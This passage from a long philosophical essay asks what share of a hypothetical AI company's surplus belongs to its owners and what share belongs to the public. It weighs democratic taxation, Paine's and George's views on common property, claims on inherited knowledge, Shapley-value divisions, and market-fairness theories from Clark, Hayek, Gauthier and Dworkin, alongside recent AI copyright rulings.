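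This doesn't fully answer Simmons, because making a decision fairly doesn't by itself give a state the right to make it for someone who never joined. But his objection is mainly about whether the co-founder has a duty to obey. Some philosophers he discusses use a weaker idea of legitimacy, under which a state may be permitted to enforce a law that people have no duty to obey. The state would then do no wrong by collecting the levy, even though the co-founder wouldn't wrong the state by trying to avoid it. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, calls laws that fail to bind some of the people they address "authority gaps", and suggests that democratic states may have fewer of them.

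### Shareholders and workers abroad

A national vote is harder to defend to people who can't take part in it, such as foreign shareholders. If foreigners owned 30% of the example firm, a 50% levy would take $450 billion from them.

These shareholders are in some ways the easiest to answer. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. A Norwegian fund that buys American shares, knowing that Congress can change the tax rate, is in much the same position. Christiano's argument for an equal vote also applies most clearly where people have roughly equal stakes in how a whole society develops. A foreign shareholder's stake in one company is narrower than that of an American resident, who depends on the country's schools, courts and hospitals. Foreigners do need protection from a legislature that would readily tax them because they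 can't vote, so the levy should fall on them and on American shareholders at the same rate.

A translator in Nairobi has a stronger complaint. She may lose her work to the same AI system as a translator in Chicago, but she never chose to invest and can't vote for a share of the proceeds. If the American government divided the $1.5 trillion from a 50% levy equally among its citizens, each would get about $4,400 and she would get nothing.

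Christiano doesn't think that borders have any ultimate moral significance. He says outsiders should respect a democratic country's decisions but should also have some say in what happens there. For now, he thinks that say has to come through negotiations between governments, which must be representative and not take unfair advantage of one another. Kenya's government could negotiate on the translator's behalf, though it would have little to bargain with. An American vote might therefore give Congress the right to tax the owners without giving Americans a right to keep all the money.

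It isn't clear that the United States is the right country to collect the tax. The firm might have engineers in California, data centres in Ireland, customers in Kenya and shareholders in Japan. In *Illusions of Justice in International Taxation*, Kern criticises the popular idea that each state is entitled to tax income from economic activity in its territory, in proportion to the income produced there. The same arguments cast doubt on the idea that a state should tax only its own members, on their worldwide income. If neither idea is sound, countries will have to agree on how to divide the tax, and no single electorate can decide that for the others.

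### What a democracy may take from the example firm

On this view, the public's share of the $3 trillion doesn't depend on the owners' agreement. If Congress passed a general tax of 50% on surplus before the investors put in their $100 billion, and could measure the surplus, the public would receive $960 billion and the owners would be entitled to the remaining $2.04 trillion. The owners could campaign for a lower rate but couldn't refuse to pay. A tax that took everything would be a bad rule, because nobody would invest and the worst off would gain nothing. Even a special levy of 1%, worth $30 billion, would be illegitimate if Congress imposed it to punish the founder for her opinions.

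The owners' consent isn't always enough, either. If the owners offered the president 5% of the shares, they might expect lighter regulation or government contracts in return, and the public's representatives would need to approve that bargain.

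## The view that the public already owns part of the gains

Murphy and Nagel think that just laws determine how much of an AI firm's gains belongs to the public. According to an older argument, the public owns a share before any legislature votes. If the firm used something that belonged to everyone, such as land or the knowledge of earlier generations, the owners never had a right to withhold part of its value. On this view, a government that taxed the firm would be much like a landlord collecting rent. It would not need the owners' consent, and a legislature that set the tax at zero would be giving away public property.

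### Paine's tenth

Thomas Paine, the English-born revolutionary writer, proposed a fund on this basis in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He argued that the earth in its uncultivated state was the common property of the human race. Farmers who cultivated it made it about ten times as valuable, and Paine held that the added value was rightly theirs. But nobody could separate the improvements from the land, so the farmers ended up owning both. Paine thought that more than half the people in every nation had lost their natural inheritance this way, without compensation. He concluded that every owner of cultivated land owed the community a ground-rent, a payment for the land without its improvements.

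Paine wanted a national fund to pay everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. He would finance it by taking a tenth of what people left to sons and daughters, and a fifth of what they left to more distant relatives and strangers. The prime minister, William Pitt, had estimated all the property in England at £1,300 million. Paine reckoned that it passed to new owners through death about once every thirty years, or about £43 million a year.

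| Paine's fund for England | Pounds a year |
| --- | --- |
| 10% of £30 million left to sons and daughters | 3,000,000 |
| 20% of £13.3 million left to others | 2,666,666 |
| Total income | 5,666,666 |
| £10 each for 400,000 people over 50 | 4,000,000 |
| £15 each for 90,000 people turning 21 | 1,350,000 |
| Left over for younger blind and disabled people | 316,666 |

Paine saw the payments as compensation for lost property, so rich people could claim them too. "It is not charity but a right", he wrote. He didn't blame the existing landowners, and he proposed collecting the money at death partly to avoid disturbing them. He also told the rich that they would gain from better protection of the nine-tenths they kept. But his plan did not depend on their agreement, because he thought individuals should not be free to choose whether to do justice. Paine offered £100 of his own to a fund in France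 and the same to one in England, but he insisted that private charity could relieve only a little of the misery.

Thomas Paine's argument about land doesn't explain why he would also tax people's other property. His separate argument for that tax is the one that matters for AI. He argued that a person alone on an island, or even a continent, could never become rich. In his view, whatever people accumulate beyond what their own hands produce comes from living in society, so they owe society part of it back.

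Paine never calculated how large that part should be. A tenth fits his claim that cultivation had multiplied the value of land by ten, but he applied the same fraction to everything else without giving a reason. A tenth of the example firm would be $300 billion, which the owners could pay and still keep far more than their required return.

### George on land

The American economist Henry George wanted to take much more from landowners. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he proposed that the state tax away nearly all the rental value of land and abolish every other tax. Suppose an empty plot in a growing city rises in value from $10,000 to $1 million because other people have built homes, shops and roads around it, while its owner has done nothing. George concluded that this value belonged to the community that had created it. Landowners could still keep their titles, sell their land and leave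 it to their children, because "it is only necessary to confiscate rent".

Many owners had paid the full price for their land in good faith. In the chapter *Claim of Land Owners to Compensation*, George answered that the common law gives nothing to a person who innocently buys land that belongs to someone else. John Stuart Mill had proposed a gentler plan, under which the state would record land's current value and take only later increases. If the city plot rose from $1 million to $1.2 million, Mill would take $200,000 and George would take nearly all the rent on the whole $1.2 million. George thought Mill's plan might be better than nothing, but he regarded rent as a new robbery every year and argued that having put up with it in the past was no reason to let it continue.

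George's argument does not extend to AI models, even though economists also use "rent" for a company's surplus. He wanted to tax the value of land, which nobody had made. He complained that landowners were taking "the fruits of the inventor's patient effort", which he wanted inventors to keep. On his theory, the public would own the value of the ground under the example firm's data centres but not the value of the AI models running inside them.

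### Equal shares of nature

Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but they hold that everyone has an equal claim to the natural world. Like Nozick's proviso, their theory limits how much of nature a person may take, but it bases the limit on a standard of equality (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, argues that because no human made the land, air and minerals, there is no reason for whoever claims them first to get all the benefit.

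In Vallentyne's view, this doesn't give everybody a veto over the use of nature, because people could hardly do anything if they needed everyone's agreement before they stood on a piece of ground or picked an apple. They may take natural resources even if others object, as long as they pay the others for anything beyond a fair share. They owe this payment whether or not they agree to it.

Left-libertarians disagree about what a fair share is. Suppose one of ten villagers claims the only spring, and the right to it would fetch $1,000 a year at auction. Nozick would require her only to make up for what the others had lost, perhaps $20 each if there is a river nearby. George and the political philosopher Hillel Steiner would give each villager an equal share of the $1,000, so she would keep $100 and pay out $900. Michael Otsuka, another philosopher, would give a larger share to a villager whose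 disability left him with worse prospects, because Otsuka thinks people should have equal opportunities for well-being. Vallentyne agrees, and also thinks the shares must change with the population, so if ten more people arrived, they would have a claim too.

Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, extends this to manufactured goods. Everything people make ultimately comes from natural resources, so a person's title to it can be no better than the titles to those resources. He wants the owners of natural resources to pay their value into a global fund that everyone would share equally. In his view this is redress for taking too much of nature, not help for the needy. He also counts genes as part of nature, and would tax parents on the value of the genes their children inherit.

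The example firm needs land, water and copper. If these accounted for 5% of its value, roughly the most that natural resources contribute to the world's income, the payment would be $150 billion. The firm might owe less if it rented its land and bought its copper at the full market price, because the landlord and the mining company would then have received the value of those resources and should pay it into the fund.

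Knowledge doesn't fit this theory well, because people made it. Vallentyne says almost all libertarians think abandoned objects return to the commons, and one could say the same of calculus, whose inventors died three centuries ago. But Vallentyne bases the payment on the competitive price of what a person takes, and that price is zero for something everyone can use at once without using it up. So the firm would owe nothing for its engineers' use of calculus.

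### Inherited knowledge

Herbert Simon, an American economist who also helped found the field of AI, directly claimed a share of human knowledge for the public. In *A Basic Income for All*, he started from the enormous difference in incomes between rich and poor countries. He thought it arose largely because people in rich countries have access to much more social capital, by which he meant mainly stored knowledge, including the skills of running organisations and governments. He thought laziness explained very little of the difference.

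Simon estimated that social capital produces at least about 90% of income in countries like the United States. He wrote that one could argue, on moral grounds, for a flat income tax of 90% to return that wealth to "its real owners". He also described a 70% tax, with half the revenue paying for all existing government programmes and the rest giving each inhabitant about $8,000 a year. People would keep 30% of their incomes, three times the 10% that he guessed they had earned themselves.

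Alperovitz and Daly (2008), in *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, reach a similar figure from economic history. Americans produce about fifteen times as much per hour as they did in 1870, although they are no cleverer and work no harder. The economist Robert Solow attributed nearly 90% of productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 to technical change, and William Baumol attributed nearly 90% of current output to innovation since 1870.

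Alperovitz and Daly also think that most inventors are replaceable. They told James Lardner, in the interview *Unjust Deserts*, that Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a patent on the telephone on the same day as Elisha Gray. In their view, people would still have had personal computers without Bill Gates, but not without arithmetic and the earlier programming languages. Yet they propose much lower taxes than Simon did, such as a 2% annual tax on the wealth of the richest 5% of households to pay for education. They say they don't want to tax it all away.

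These percentages are weak evidence about who owns the gains. Solow credited technical change with whatever growth he could not explain by labour and capital. Neither his figure nor Baumol's separates knowledge that people inherited from knowledge that companies paid researchers to discover. Simon's comparison suggests that an American engineer would earn far less in a poor country, but it doesn't show that the difference belongs to her American neighbours, who inherited the same knowledge.

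Bradley Watson's review *Unjust Deserts* (2009) adds that if past society produced today's wealth, then past society has the claim to it, not the people alive now. One could answer that the dead left their knowledge to everybody, as a grandmother might leave her house to all her grandchildren. A grandchild who rented out the whole house and kept the money would owe the others their shares. But unlike the house, knowledge such as calculus can be used by everyone at once. The argument from inheritance is stronger against the idea that founders deserve their fortunes, because so much of what made them rich was luck. But on Rawls's view founders can be entitled to fortunes they don't deserve, so it doesn't follow that the public owns those fortunes.

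### Whose consent is missing

AI developers have used this inheritance unusually directly, by copying a great deal of it. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders says they built AI on "the collective knowledge of humanity", mostly without asking or paying the people who produced it. The American law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz make a similar case for the equity levy he later introduced. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they defend it partly as corrective justice, which means making good a wrong. They say companies often took people's work and data without consent, and that the models would be worthless without that material.

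Owners object that a levy would take their shares without their consent, but the writers whose books trained the models can object that nobody asked for their consent either. If the writers are right, a firm that offers the public 5% of its shares as a gift is really repaying a small part of what it owes.

Sanders combines two claims that call for different remedies. If a firm stole a novelist's book, it needed her permission and owes her money. If her book belonged to the common stock of human knowledge, the firm didn't need her permission and owes something to everyone. A dividend for all Americans would give the novelist as much as someone who has never written anything.

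The Swedish political scientist Markus Furendal (2024) treats these claims separately in *Collective ownership of AI*. He thinks licences could pay people who made identifiable works, such as Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist whose style image generators often imitated. The software company Adobe has bought short videos of people walking or opening doors to train a model. But licensing wouldn't work for the data most people leave behind in everyday life online. Such data has value only in huge quantities, and people who sell their own usually get between $5 and $15 a month.

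It is also hard to say what these people have agreed to. Since 2008, programmers have answered one another's questions on Stack Overflow, an internet forum. When the company that runs it sold AI developers access to the answers, some of the programmers objected. The company pointed to a clause in its terms of service that made the answers its property. Many programmers had accepted that clause long before they could have known about this use. AI investors should hesitate to side with the company. If a general clause can bind programmers to a use they didn't foresee, then buying shares in a country whose legislature can change the tax rate presumably binds investors to taxes they didn't foresee.

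Furendal suggests treating online data as a digital commons, a resource that everybody owns together. AI firms would then be like the landowners who enclosed common pastures, and they would owe compensation for much the same reason as Paine's landowners. The obvious objection is that copying a website, unlike enclosing a pasture, doesn't stop others from using it. Furendal notes that the data might instead be like a stream. A company that builds a hydroelectric plant on it owns the electricity, but the water flows on to anyone else who wants to build one.

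He answers that AI firms had an opportunity that won't come again, because the internet was full of good human writing and AI-generated text is now filling it up. AI may also ruin the news organisations that pay people to write well. If so, the firms would be doing harm, but they should pay according to the damage, not their own value. Several competing models have also been trained on much the same material, which suggests that the first firms to use it did not stop others from using it.

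Furendal concedes that the argument from the commons shows only that AI firms owe fair compensation. A basic income or a capital grant like Paine's might provide it without giving the public any shares. He finds the case for public ownership more convincing when it rests on the danger that a few AI companies will become too powerful for democracies to control.

### Would the argument justify taking anything?

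The American legal scholar Ilya Somin replied to Sanders in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy. He argues that the appeal to collective knowledge "could justify confiscating virtually any property". Houses, cars and refrigerators all depend on earlier generations' discoveries, and Somin's own work on democracy draws on ideas from ancient Greece. In his view, AI firms build on others' knowledge, as almost everyone does, but they also add something important of their own. If they used people's work illegally, Somin says, those people should sue, because a levy would transfer the illegal profit to the government without compensating them.

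Simon would have accepted much of this. He wanted to tax all income, including income from refrigerators and books, and Paine wanted a tenth of everybody's estate. Governments already tax refrigerator companies, and few people call that confiscation. So it isn't absurd that the argument applies to everyone, but that makes it an argument for a general tax rather than for the levy Sanders proposes on the largest AI companies.

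To single out AI firms, he needs to explain why they owe more than a refrigerator company does. One difference is that AI firms copied the works themselves, while a refrigerator engineer learned physics from a textbook that somebody had paid for. AI can also take customers from the people whose work trained it, as a translation system may do to a translator. These are good reasons to pay the author and the translator, but not reasons to pay everyone the same amount.

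A lawsuit is practical for the novelist, and courts are already hearing claims like hers, but it is much less useful to someone whose forum posts were worth $10 a month. It would rarely be worth hiring a lawyer to recover $120 for a year's data, but for 340 million Americans the total would be about $41 billion. A public fund could collect that for all of them, so a levy can sometimes recover money that individual lawsuits can't. Yet $41 billion is only about 1.4% of the example firm's value, and even ten years of payments would come to about 14%. A firm that used people's data without permission owes them for the data and perhaps damages, but not half its value.

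### How much the shared knowledge adds

Bearer-Friend and Polcz could reply that there would be no tower without the bricks, but there would be no tower without the builder either. Suppose an AI lab and public knowledge together produce something worth 100, and neither produces anything without the other. Each then adds 100, although there is only 100 to divide. Asking how far Gates would have got without inherited knowledge can't settle his share, because that knowledge would have produced no software without programmers.

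A common way to divide such a total is the Shapley value, which gives each contributor the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the contributors could join. The lab and the knowledge each add 100 when they join second and nothing when they join first, so each gets 50.

Now suppose there are five labs and any one of them could do the job. The knowledge adds 100 unless it comes first, before there is a lab to use it. With six contributors, it comes first in a sixth of the orders, so its average contribution is 83.3. A particular lab adds 100 only if the knowledge comes first and that lab comes second, which happens in one order out of thirty, so each lab gets 3.3. With nine such labs, the knowledge would get the 90% that Simon claimed for it.

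| Interchangeable labs | Public knowledge | Each lab | All labs together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 90 | 1.1 | 10 |

The calculation supports Alperovitz and Daly's view that people deserve less credit for an invention if somebody else was about to make it. But the shares depend heavily on how one counts the contributors. If the single lab also needs a chipmaker and a power company, there are four essential contributors, and public knowledge gets 25 instead of 50. If mathematics, computer science and written language count as three separate contributors alongside the lab, public knowledge gets 75. The formula doesn't determine which count is right. It also treats public knowledge as something that could be withheld, though nobody could withdraw arithmetic from the labs. A single translator would get almost nothing, because the labs could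 easily have done without that person's work.

Even if we could measure each person's contribution precisely, contributing would not make that person an owner. The founder's mathematics teacher, like Huemer's truck driver, was paid for her work and owns no shares. Also, if the labs really were interchangeable, they would compete by cutting prices, and much of the 100 would go to their customers before anyone could tax it.

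### Alaska's oil

Sanders calls the knowledge behind AI a public resource far more valuable than oil, and compares his proposed fund with Alaska's. Alaska owned the land over its main oil field and leased it to oil companies. It charged them royalties and, from 1976, put part of the money into a fund that pays residents a yearly dividend. The companies knew about the royalties before they drilled, and the state was selling something it could have kept. But no government owned the novels and forum posts that trained AI models, and no AI firm signed a lease for them. Oil is also used up when it is burned, while a text is still there after a model has been trained on it.

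Governments could still follow Alaska's example for future models. Congress, for instance, could require any firm that trains a model on published work to pay a royalty into a public fund. Investors would know the terms in advance, and a firm that disliked them could train on material it had made or bought. But Congress would then be creating a new public property right, as Murphy and Nagel think legislatures may, rather than collecting an existing debt.

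This view also raises the question of which public owns the resource. Alaskans have a reasonable claim to oil under Alaska, but humanity's collective knowledge presumably belongs to all of humanity. Steiner and Vallentyne would share the value of natural resources worldwide, and Furendal warns that nationalising Silicon Valley's companies would leave most people without any influence. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so on Sanders's own premise they have a claim to about 4% of whatever the public owns.

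### What the public owns of the example firm

Using the Shapley value to divide the example firm should start with repaying the investors, since their money and the risk they took were contributions too. That leaves a surplus of $1.92 trillion. If the firm and public knowledge were equally essential, the public would own $960 billion of it, and the owners could not refuse to hand that over, just as a tenant cannot refuse to pay rent. Shared across the world, this would be about $115 each, or $39 billion for all Americans together. With five interchangeable labs, the public would own $1.6 trillion, or 83.3% of the surplus. Taking 83.3% of the firm's whole value instead would leave the owners with $500 billion, less than half of what they needed to expect in order to invest. Taking Simon's 90% would leave them with $300 billion.

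The public doesn't own any of these sums in the way that Alaska owned its oil. The owners can't refuse to pay for natural resources they took without paying, or for work they had no right to use, but those debts would probably come to much less than half the firm, and many would be owed to particular people. Beyond those debts, the firm's reliance on shared knowledge is a good reason for a legislature to tax its surplus, and a good answer to founders who say they made $3 trillion by themselves. The right to collect the tax would still have to come from the legislature.

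## What a fair market process entitles AI owners to

Even founders who owe something for using public knowledge can argue that they won the rest of their gains fairly. They took a risk, customers chose their product, and rivals were free to make a better one. Whether this gives them a right to those gains depends on what makes a market fair, and on how far a fair market justifies the gains people make in it.

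A fair market process may have to meet up to six conditions:

- Nobody uses force or fraud.
- Firms properly acquire their inputs, such as land and books.
- Firms face real competition.
- Firms pay for the harm they do to others.
- Anyone can invest on the same terms.
- People start from fair positions, so that nobody's money comes from an earlier injustice.

The main views differ over which conditions a market process must meet to be fair. Almost everyone accepts a ban on force and fraud. Another possible condition is fair starting positions, which few real markets have come close to meeting. Owners aren't necessarily entitled to more under a view with more conditions.

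| View | Conditions it needs | What the owners may then claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whatever people get by just steps is theirs | No force or fraud; properly acquired inputs | The whole $3 trillion |
| People deserve what they contribute | No force or fraud; properly acquired inputs; real competition; payment for harms | Their contribution, less the cost of public services that benefit them |
| Market rewards are useful, whether or not people deserve them | No force or fraud; freedom to compete; the same laws for everyone | Whatever general laws leave them |
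| A perfectly competitive market needs no correction | No force or fraud; properly acquired inputs; perfect competition; no unpaid harms | The return they needed, but not the whole surplus |
| People should live with the results of their own gambles | Fair starting positions; the same gambles open to everyone | Their winnings, less a tax that insures people against bad luck they didn't choose |

The first view in the table is Nozick's. The other four bring in competition, harm or luck.

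### Do owners deserve what they contribute?

The economist John Bates Clark, in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), argued that free competition tends to pay people what they produce. Suppose an engineer adds $300,000 a year to a firm's revenue and is paid $200,000. A rival can offer her $250,000 and still gain, so bidding continues until her pay nears $300,000. Clark thought the same process set the return on capital. He also thought it supported the right to property, because the market gave people what they had created before the state recognised it as theirs.

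This fits the engineer's salary better than the founder's fortune. Clark was describing the rates that wages and interest would reach if technology, capital, the workforce and people's wants all stopped changing. AI owners get rich because technology changes. If it stopped changing, rivals would catch up with the example firm and compete away most of its surplus. Clark also gave the entrepreneur whatever remained after the firm had paid everyone else. *Economic Essays in Honor of John Bates Clark* points out that this does not fit his own rule.

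Clark's theory also requires the payments to add up to the firm's revenue. If doubling everything a firm uses exactly doubles its output, the firm can pay each worker and machine what the last one of its kind adds, and the payments will equal its revenue. AI models don't meet this condition. Suppose a firm spends $10 billion training a model, after which each answer costs a tenth of a cent. Under the competition Clark had in mind, the price of an answer would fall towards a tenth of a cent and the firm would never recover its $10 billion. A firm that does recover it must charge more than a tenth of a cent per answer. The higher price may be reasonable, but the firm can't then use Clark's theory to show that it receives only what it contributes.

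Gregory Mankiw, one of the two economists behind the height tax example, wants to replace utilitarianism with a theory of desert. In *Spreading the Wealth Around* (2010), he proposes that people who contribute more to society deserve higher incomes. He thinks this explains why few people resent J.K. Rowling's millions, while many resent the bonus of a banker whose firm survived only because the government bailed it out.

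Mankiw also appeals to people's freedom to leave. If a group could do better by trading only among themselves, society must be paying them less than they contribute. In 1963 Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that, as the number of traders grows, the only outcomes that give no group a reason to leave are those of a competitive market.

That result requires many traders on both sides. Suppose a single AI lab can serve 1,000 customers at no cost, and each values the service at $100. The lab earns nothing without customers, and they get nothing without the lab. Whether the lab keeps all $100,000, half of it or none, no group could do better by leaving, so the freedom to leave gives the lab no claim to any particular share. With two identical labs, the customers could deal with either, and the only stable outcome leaves both labs with nothing.

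Mankiw's theory doesn't give owners a veto, because it allows taxes that don't need each owner's agreement. He would tax firms for harming bystanders, and charge people for public services according to how much they benefit. He thinks charging by benefit could justify progressive taxes, since the rich have more property for the police and courts to protect. Like Foster, he accepts taxes to relieve poverty, because many well-off taxpayers want it relieved too.

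Robert Solow, in *Greg Mankiw and the One Percent*, objects that contributing more is different from deserving more. People born clever, beautiful or tall may be paid more in the market, but they did nothing to earn those advantages. The philosopher Peter Baumann (2014), in *Defending the One Percent?*, says Mankiw's theory lacks a criterion of what people deserve income for, a way to measure it, and a rule for converting it into dollars. The missing conversion rule is especially important for AI. Even if everyone agreed that the founder of the example firm had contributed twice as much as her best engineer, it would not follow that she deserved twice as much money.

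### Hayek's defence of undeserved fortunes

In *Equality, Value, and Merit*, a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek called the claim that the market rewards merit "indefensible" and thought the market's defenders should stop making it. By merit he meant praiseworthy conduct, not the value of the result to other people. One researcher may work hard for twenty years and find nothing, while another makes a fortune from an accidental discovery. To reward their merit, an official would have to know what each of them knew, how hard they tried and what they sacrificed. Hayek thought no official could know this, and that people should be free partly because they know things about their own work that officials don't.

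Hayek's argument suits risky ventures such as AI. Suppose ten teams work equally hard on different designs and only one succeeds. Hayek would let the successful team keep the gain, so that people who think they have found a better design have a reason to pursue it. Dividing the gain among all ten might seem fairer, but somebody would have to decide who may take part, since almost anyone would sign up for a tenth of $3 trillion.

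He accepted that the market often pays people more than it needs to, and mentioned a pianist who said he would perform even if he had to pay to do it. But he thought we rarely know how much less would have been enough. He also warned that a state which tries to separate earned from unearned gains is adopting a principle it can't apply generally. This is a serious objection to taxing only the surplus, because in real life nobody would know that the example firm's chance of success had been 10%.

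Hayek's argument is much weaker against a general tax. A 30% tax would leave the owners of a $3 trillion success with $2.1 trillion and the owners of a $1 trillion success with $700 billion. The larger return would still be three times the smaller, so investors could still tell which design customers were likely to value more.

Hayek rejected taxes designed to bring about a chosen distribution of wealth. But he supported help for the weak and for victims of disasters, and thought it might be best to protect every citizen against certain common risks, at a level that depended on the country's wealth. A country that AI had made rich could therefore afford generous support for displaced workers. He denied that people have a right to a share of their neighbours' wealth because they are poorer or belong to the same nation. If they had such a right, he saw no reason why it should stop at the border,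 which is a problem for anyone who wants to pay a dividend to Americans alone.

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek traced the idea of social justice to a mistake. In a passage reprinted in *Hayek on Social Justice*, he argues that people took a standard meant for how individuals treat one another and applied it to the unintended combined effects of many people's actions. *Is Social Justice a Mirage?* (2023) identifies a claim that anyone making this criticism has to answer: rules can be unjust if they predictably favour some groups over others. For example, a legislature that lets AI firms copy translations without paying doesn't choose what any translator will earn, but it does choose the rule, knowing roughly who will gain and who will lose.

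### A perfect market and a hockey player's salary

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that an ideal market would need no moral correction. *No Need for Morality* (Gauthier 1982) describes a market in which people own what they bring to it and use it as they like. Each good benefits only the person who consumes it, nobody outside a deal gains or loses from it, and no trader can influence prices. Under these conditions, people who pursue only their own interests reach a result in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Gauthier concluded that justice matters in setting up such a market, but not in what people do within it.

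AI companies do not operate in a market like this. Gauthier uses the example of a factory that pollutes too much because other people bear part of the harm. A data centre with diesel generators is in the same position. He also describes shipowners who build a lighthouse and can't charge the other ships that use it, much as a lab that publishes its research can't charge everyone who learns from it.

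Even Gauthier's ideal market can pay some people more than they would need to do the work. Arenas that were usually half full sold out when the hockey player Wayne Gretzky came to town, and his salary included a large payment for talents that nobody else could supply. The part of his pay beyond what he needed to play is called economic rent. In his later book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier held that people have no right to keep this rent for themselves. According to *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* (1992), he thought that sharing it out would not affect how the market works, because by definition Gretzky would have played without it.

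Gauthier proposed dividing the surplus as rational bargainers would. Each party begins by claiming as much as it could get without driving the others away. Its relative concession is the fraction of that claim it gives up, and his division makes the largest concession as small as possible. Suppose the example firm's owners and the public could each claim the whole $1.92 trillion surplus. If the owners took $1.5 trillion, they would give up 22% of their claim and the public would give up 78%. Equal shares of $960 billion reduce the larger concession to 50%, the lowest possible. As with the Shapley value, the result depends on who counts as a party. If three parties could each claim the whole surplus, the owners would get only $640 billion.

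One of several objections in *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* is that rents help decide who gets a scarce talent. Suppose Wilt Chamberlain would play anywhere for $30,003, and fans in Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Shreveport can all pay that. If he may not accept more, the fans who want him most can't outbid the others. The same would happen with AI engineers if the state took every dollar above the least they would accept. A 60% tax would avoid this, because the highest offer would still be worth the most after tax.

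A further objection is that buyers receive a surplus too. If Chamberlain's fans paid $250,000 for a season that was worth $300,000 to them, they gained $50,000. A customer who pays $20 a month for an AI system but would have paid $100 gains $80 a month. If nobody has a right to a surplus, it isn't obvious why the owners should have to share theirs while she keeps hers. A legislature could answer that her $80 is small and hard to measure, but that practical reason doesn't come from Gauthier's theory.

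### Chosen gambles and bad luck

Ronald Dworkin would ask what kind of luck made the owners rich. His 1981 essay on equality of resources separates option luck from brute luck. Option luck is "how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", such as whether an investor's shares rise. Brute luck comes from risks people didn't choose to take, such as being struck by a meteorite. If two people enter a casino with the same number of chips and play the same game, the loser has no complaint against the winner, because they had the same chances. By the same reasoning, people who backed AI firms that failed have no claim on those who backed one that succeeded.

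Dworkin's argument assumes that everyone began with equal resources, but a translator with $2,000 in savings had far less to invest than a fund with $10 billion. She also couldn't avoid the risk by not buying shares, since AI could take her work either way. Losing her profession is therefore mostly brute luck. This holds even if every career is a gamble, because nobody was selling insurance against machine translation when she chose hers.

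Insurance matters because it turns brute luck into option luck. A homeowner who could have bought fire insurance but didn't has taken a gamble. Where no such insurance exists, Dworkin would ask what cover people would have bought if they had equal resources and knew the general risk but not their own. The state would then collect the premiums as taxes and pay out the benefits. Suppose one worker in five will lose $30,000 a year to AI, and people would have insured $20,000 of it. The average premium would be $4,000 a year, or $640 billion across 160 million American workers, so the example firm's entire surplus would pay for only three years of cover.

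The philosopher G. A. Cohen doubted that choice justifies unequal outcomes as fully as Dworkin thought. If two equally sensible people take the same gamble and one ends up rich and the other poor, Cohen would say that their agreement to gamble makes the result legitimate but not fully just. For AI, this would mean that nobody may complain about how the winning investors got their money, although the inequality could still be regrettable. On this view, a legislature could still tax later gambles.

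### Whether taxes belong to the rules of a fair market

Suppose a casino keeps 5% of every pot and all the players know this. A player who fairly wins a $1,000 pot has a right to $950, because that is what the rules assign to the winner. She can't demand the full $1,000 on the grounds that she played fairly, and her fair play doesn't show whether 5% is a reasonable charge.

Suppose the example firm met all six conditions. One country taxes the surplus at 20% and another at 50%, and both announced their rates before anyone invested. If the states could measure the surplus, the owners would keep $2.62 trillion in the first country and $2.04 trillion in the second. The firm could have treated its customers, suppliers and rivals identically in both. A fair market process therefore doesn't determine which tax rate is right.

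The ban on force can't settle who owns the money, because we need to know who owns it before we can apply the ban. Police who recover a stolen car use force, but they don't break the ban, because the thief doesn't own the car. So a libertarian who says that the taxes themselves break the ban must first show that the money belongs to the AI owners.

Clark held a strong view of property, but it depended on the terms the state had set. *Economic Essays in Honor of John Bates Clark* reports that he called Henry George's tax on all land values "the quintessence of robbery". He pointed out that the state had told people they could put their capital into land. His argument counts against changing the terms after people have invested, but not against a tax announced in advance.

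### How AI firms got their inputs

American courts have found that AI firms acquired some, but not all, of their training material improperly. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training AI models on books was fair use, which is copying that American law allows without the author's permission. He also ruled that this did not excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library. In September he gave preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

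Other judges have reached different conclusions. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but stressed that the thirteen authors suing the company had made the wrong arguments. He thought training on books without permission would often be illegal, because AI models can flood the market with competing works. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied material from Thomson Reuters's legal database to build a rival search tool. Ross's tool did not generate text, so his decision may not apply to chatbots. All three rulings came from trial courts, and more lawsuits were under way when Somin wrote about them in The Volokh Conspiracy in June 2026.

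A firm can repair this kind of wrong without giving up its shares. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was less than 1% of the company's value at the time, which was well over $170 billion. The authors could reasonably say that this was too little, since Anthropic paid only after it had become valuable and they had no chance to bargain beforehand. But even ten times as much would be far less than half the company. A ruling that the copying was legal won't satisfy people who think authors have a moral right to control the use of their work, because they will say that the law itself is unfair.

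### Competition, public help and costs to others

Somin describes the AI market as very competitive, with several rival products and new firms entering regularly. Estimates of market share partly support him. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on access to language models, up from 12% in 2023. OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 27%, and Google had 21%. The leader had therefore lost its position within two years, but a few firms still dominated the market. A common measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of the market shares, was at least 2,770 for 2025, and American competition authorities regard anything over 1,800 as highly concentrated.

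An owner cannot easily claim both fierce competition and an enormous lasting surplus, because competition should reduce the surplus. A firm can earn a surplus that large for a while by being first with something valuable, and many people would consider that a fair reward. If the example firm were still earning far more after twenty years than its investors had required, the more likely explanations would be patents, control of scarce chips or the cost of starting a rival.

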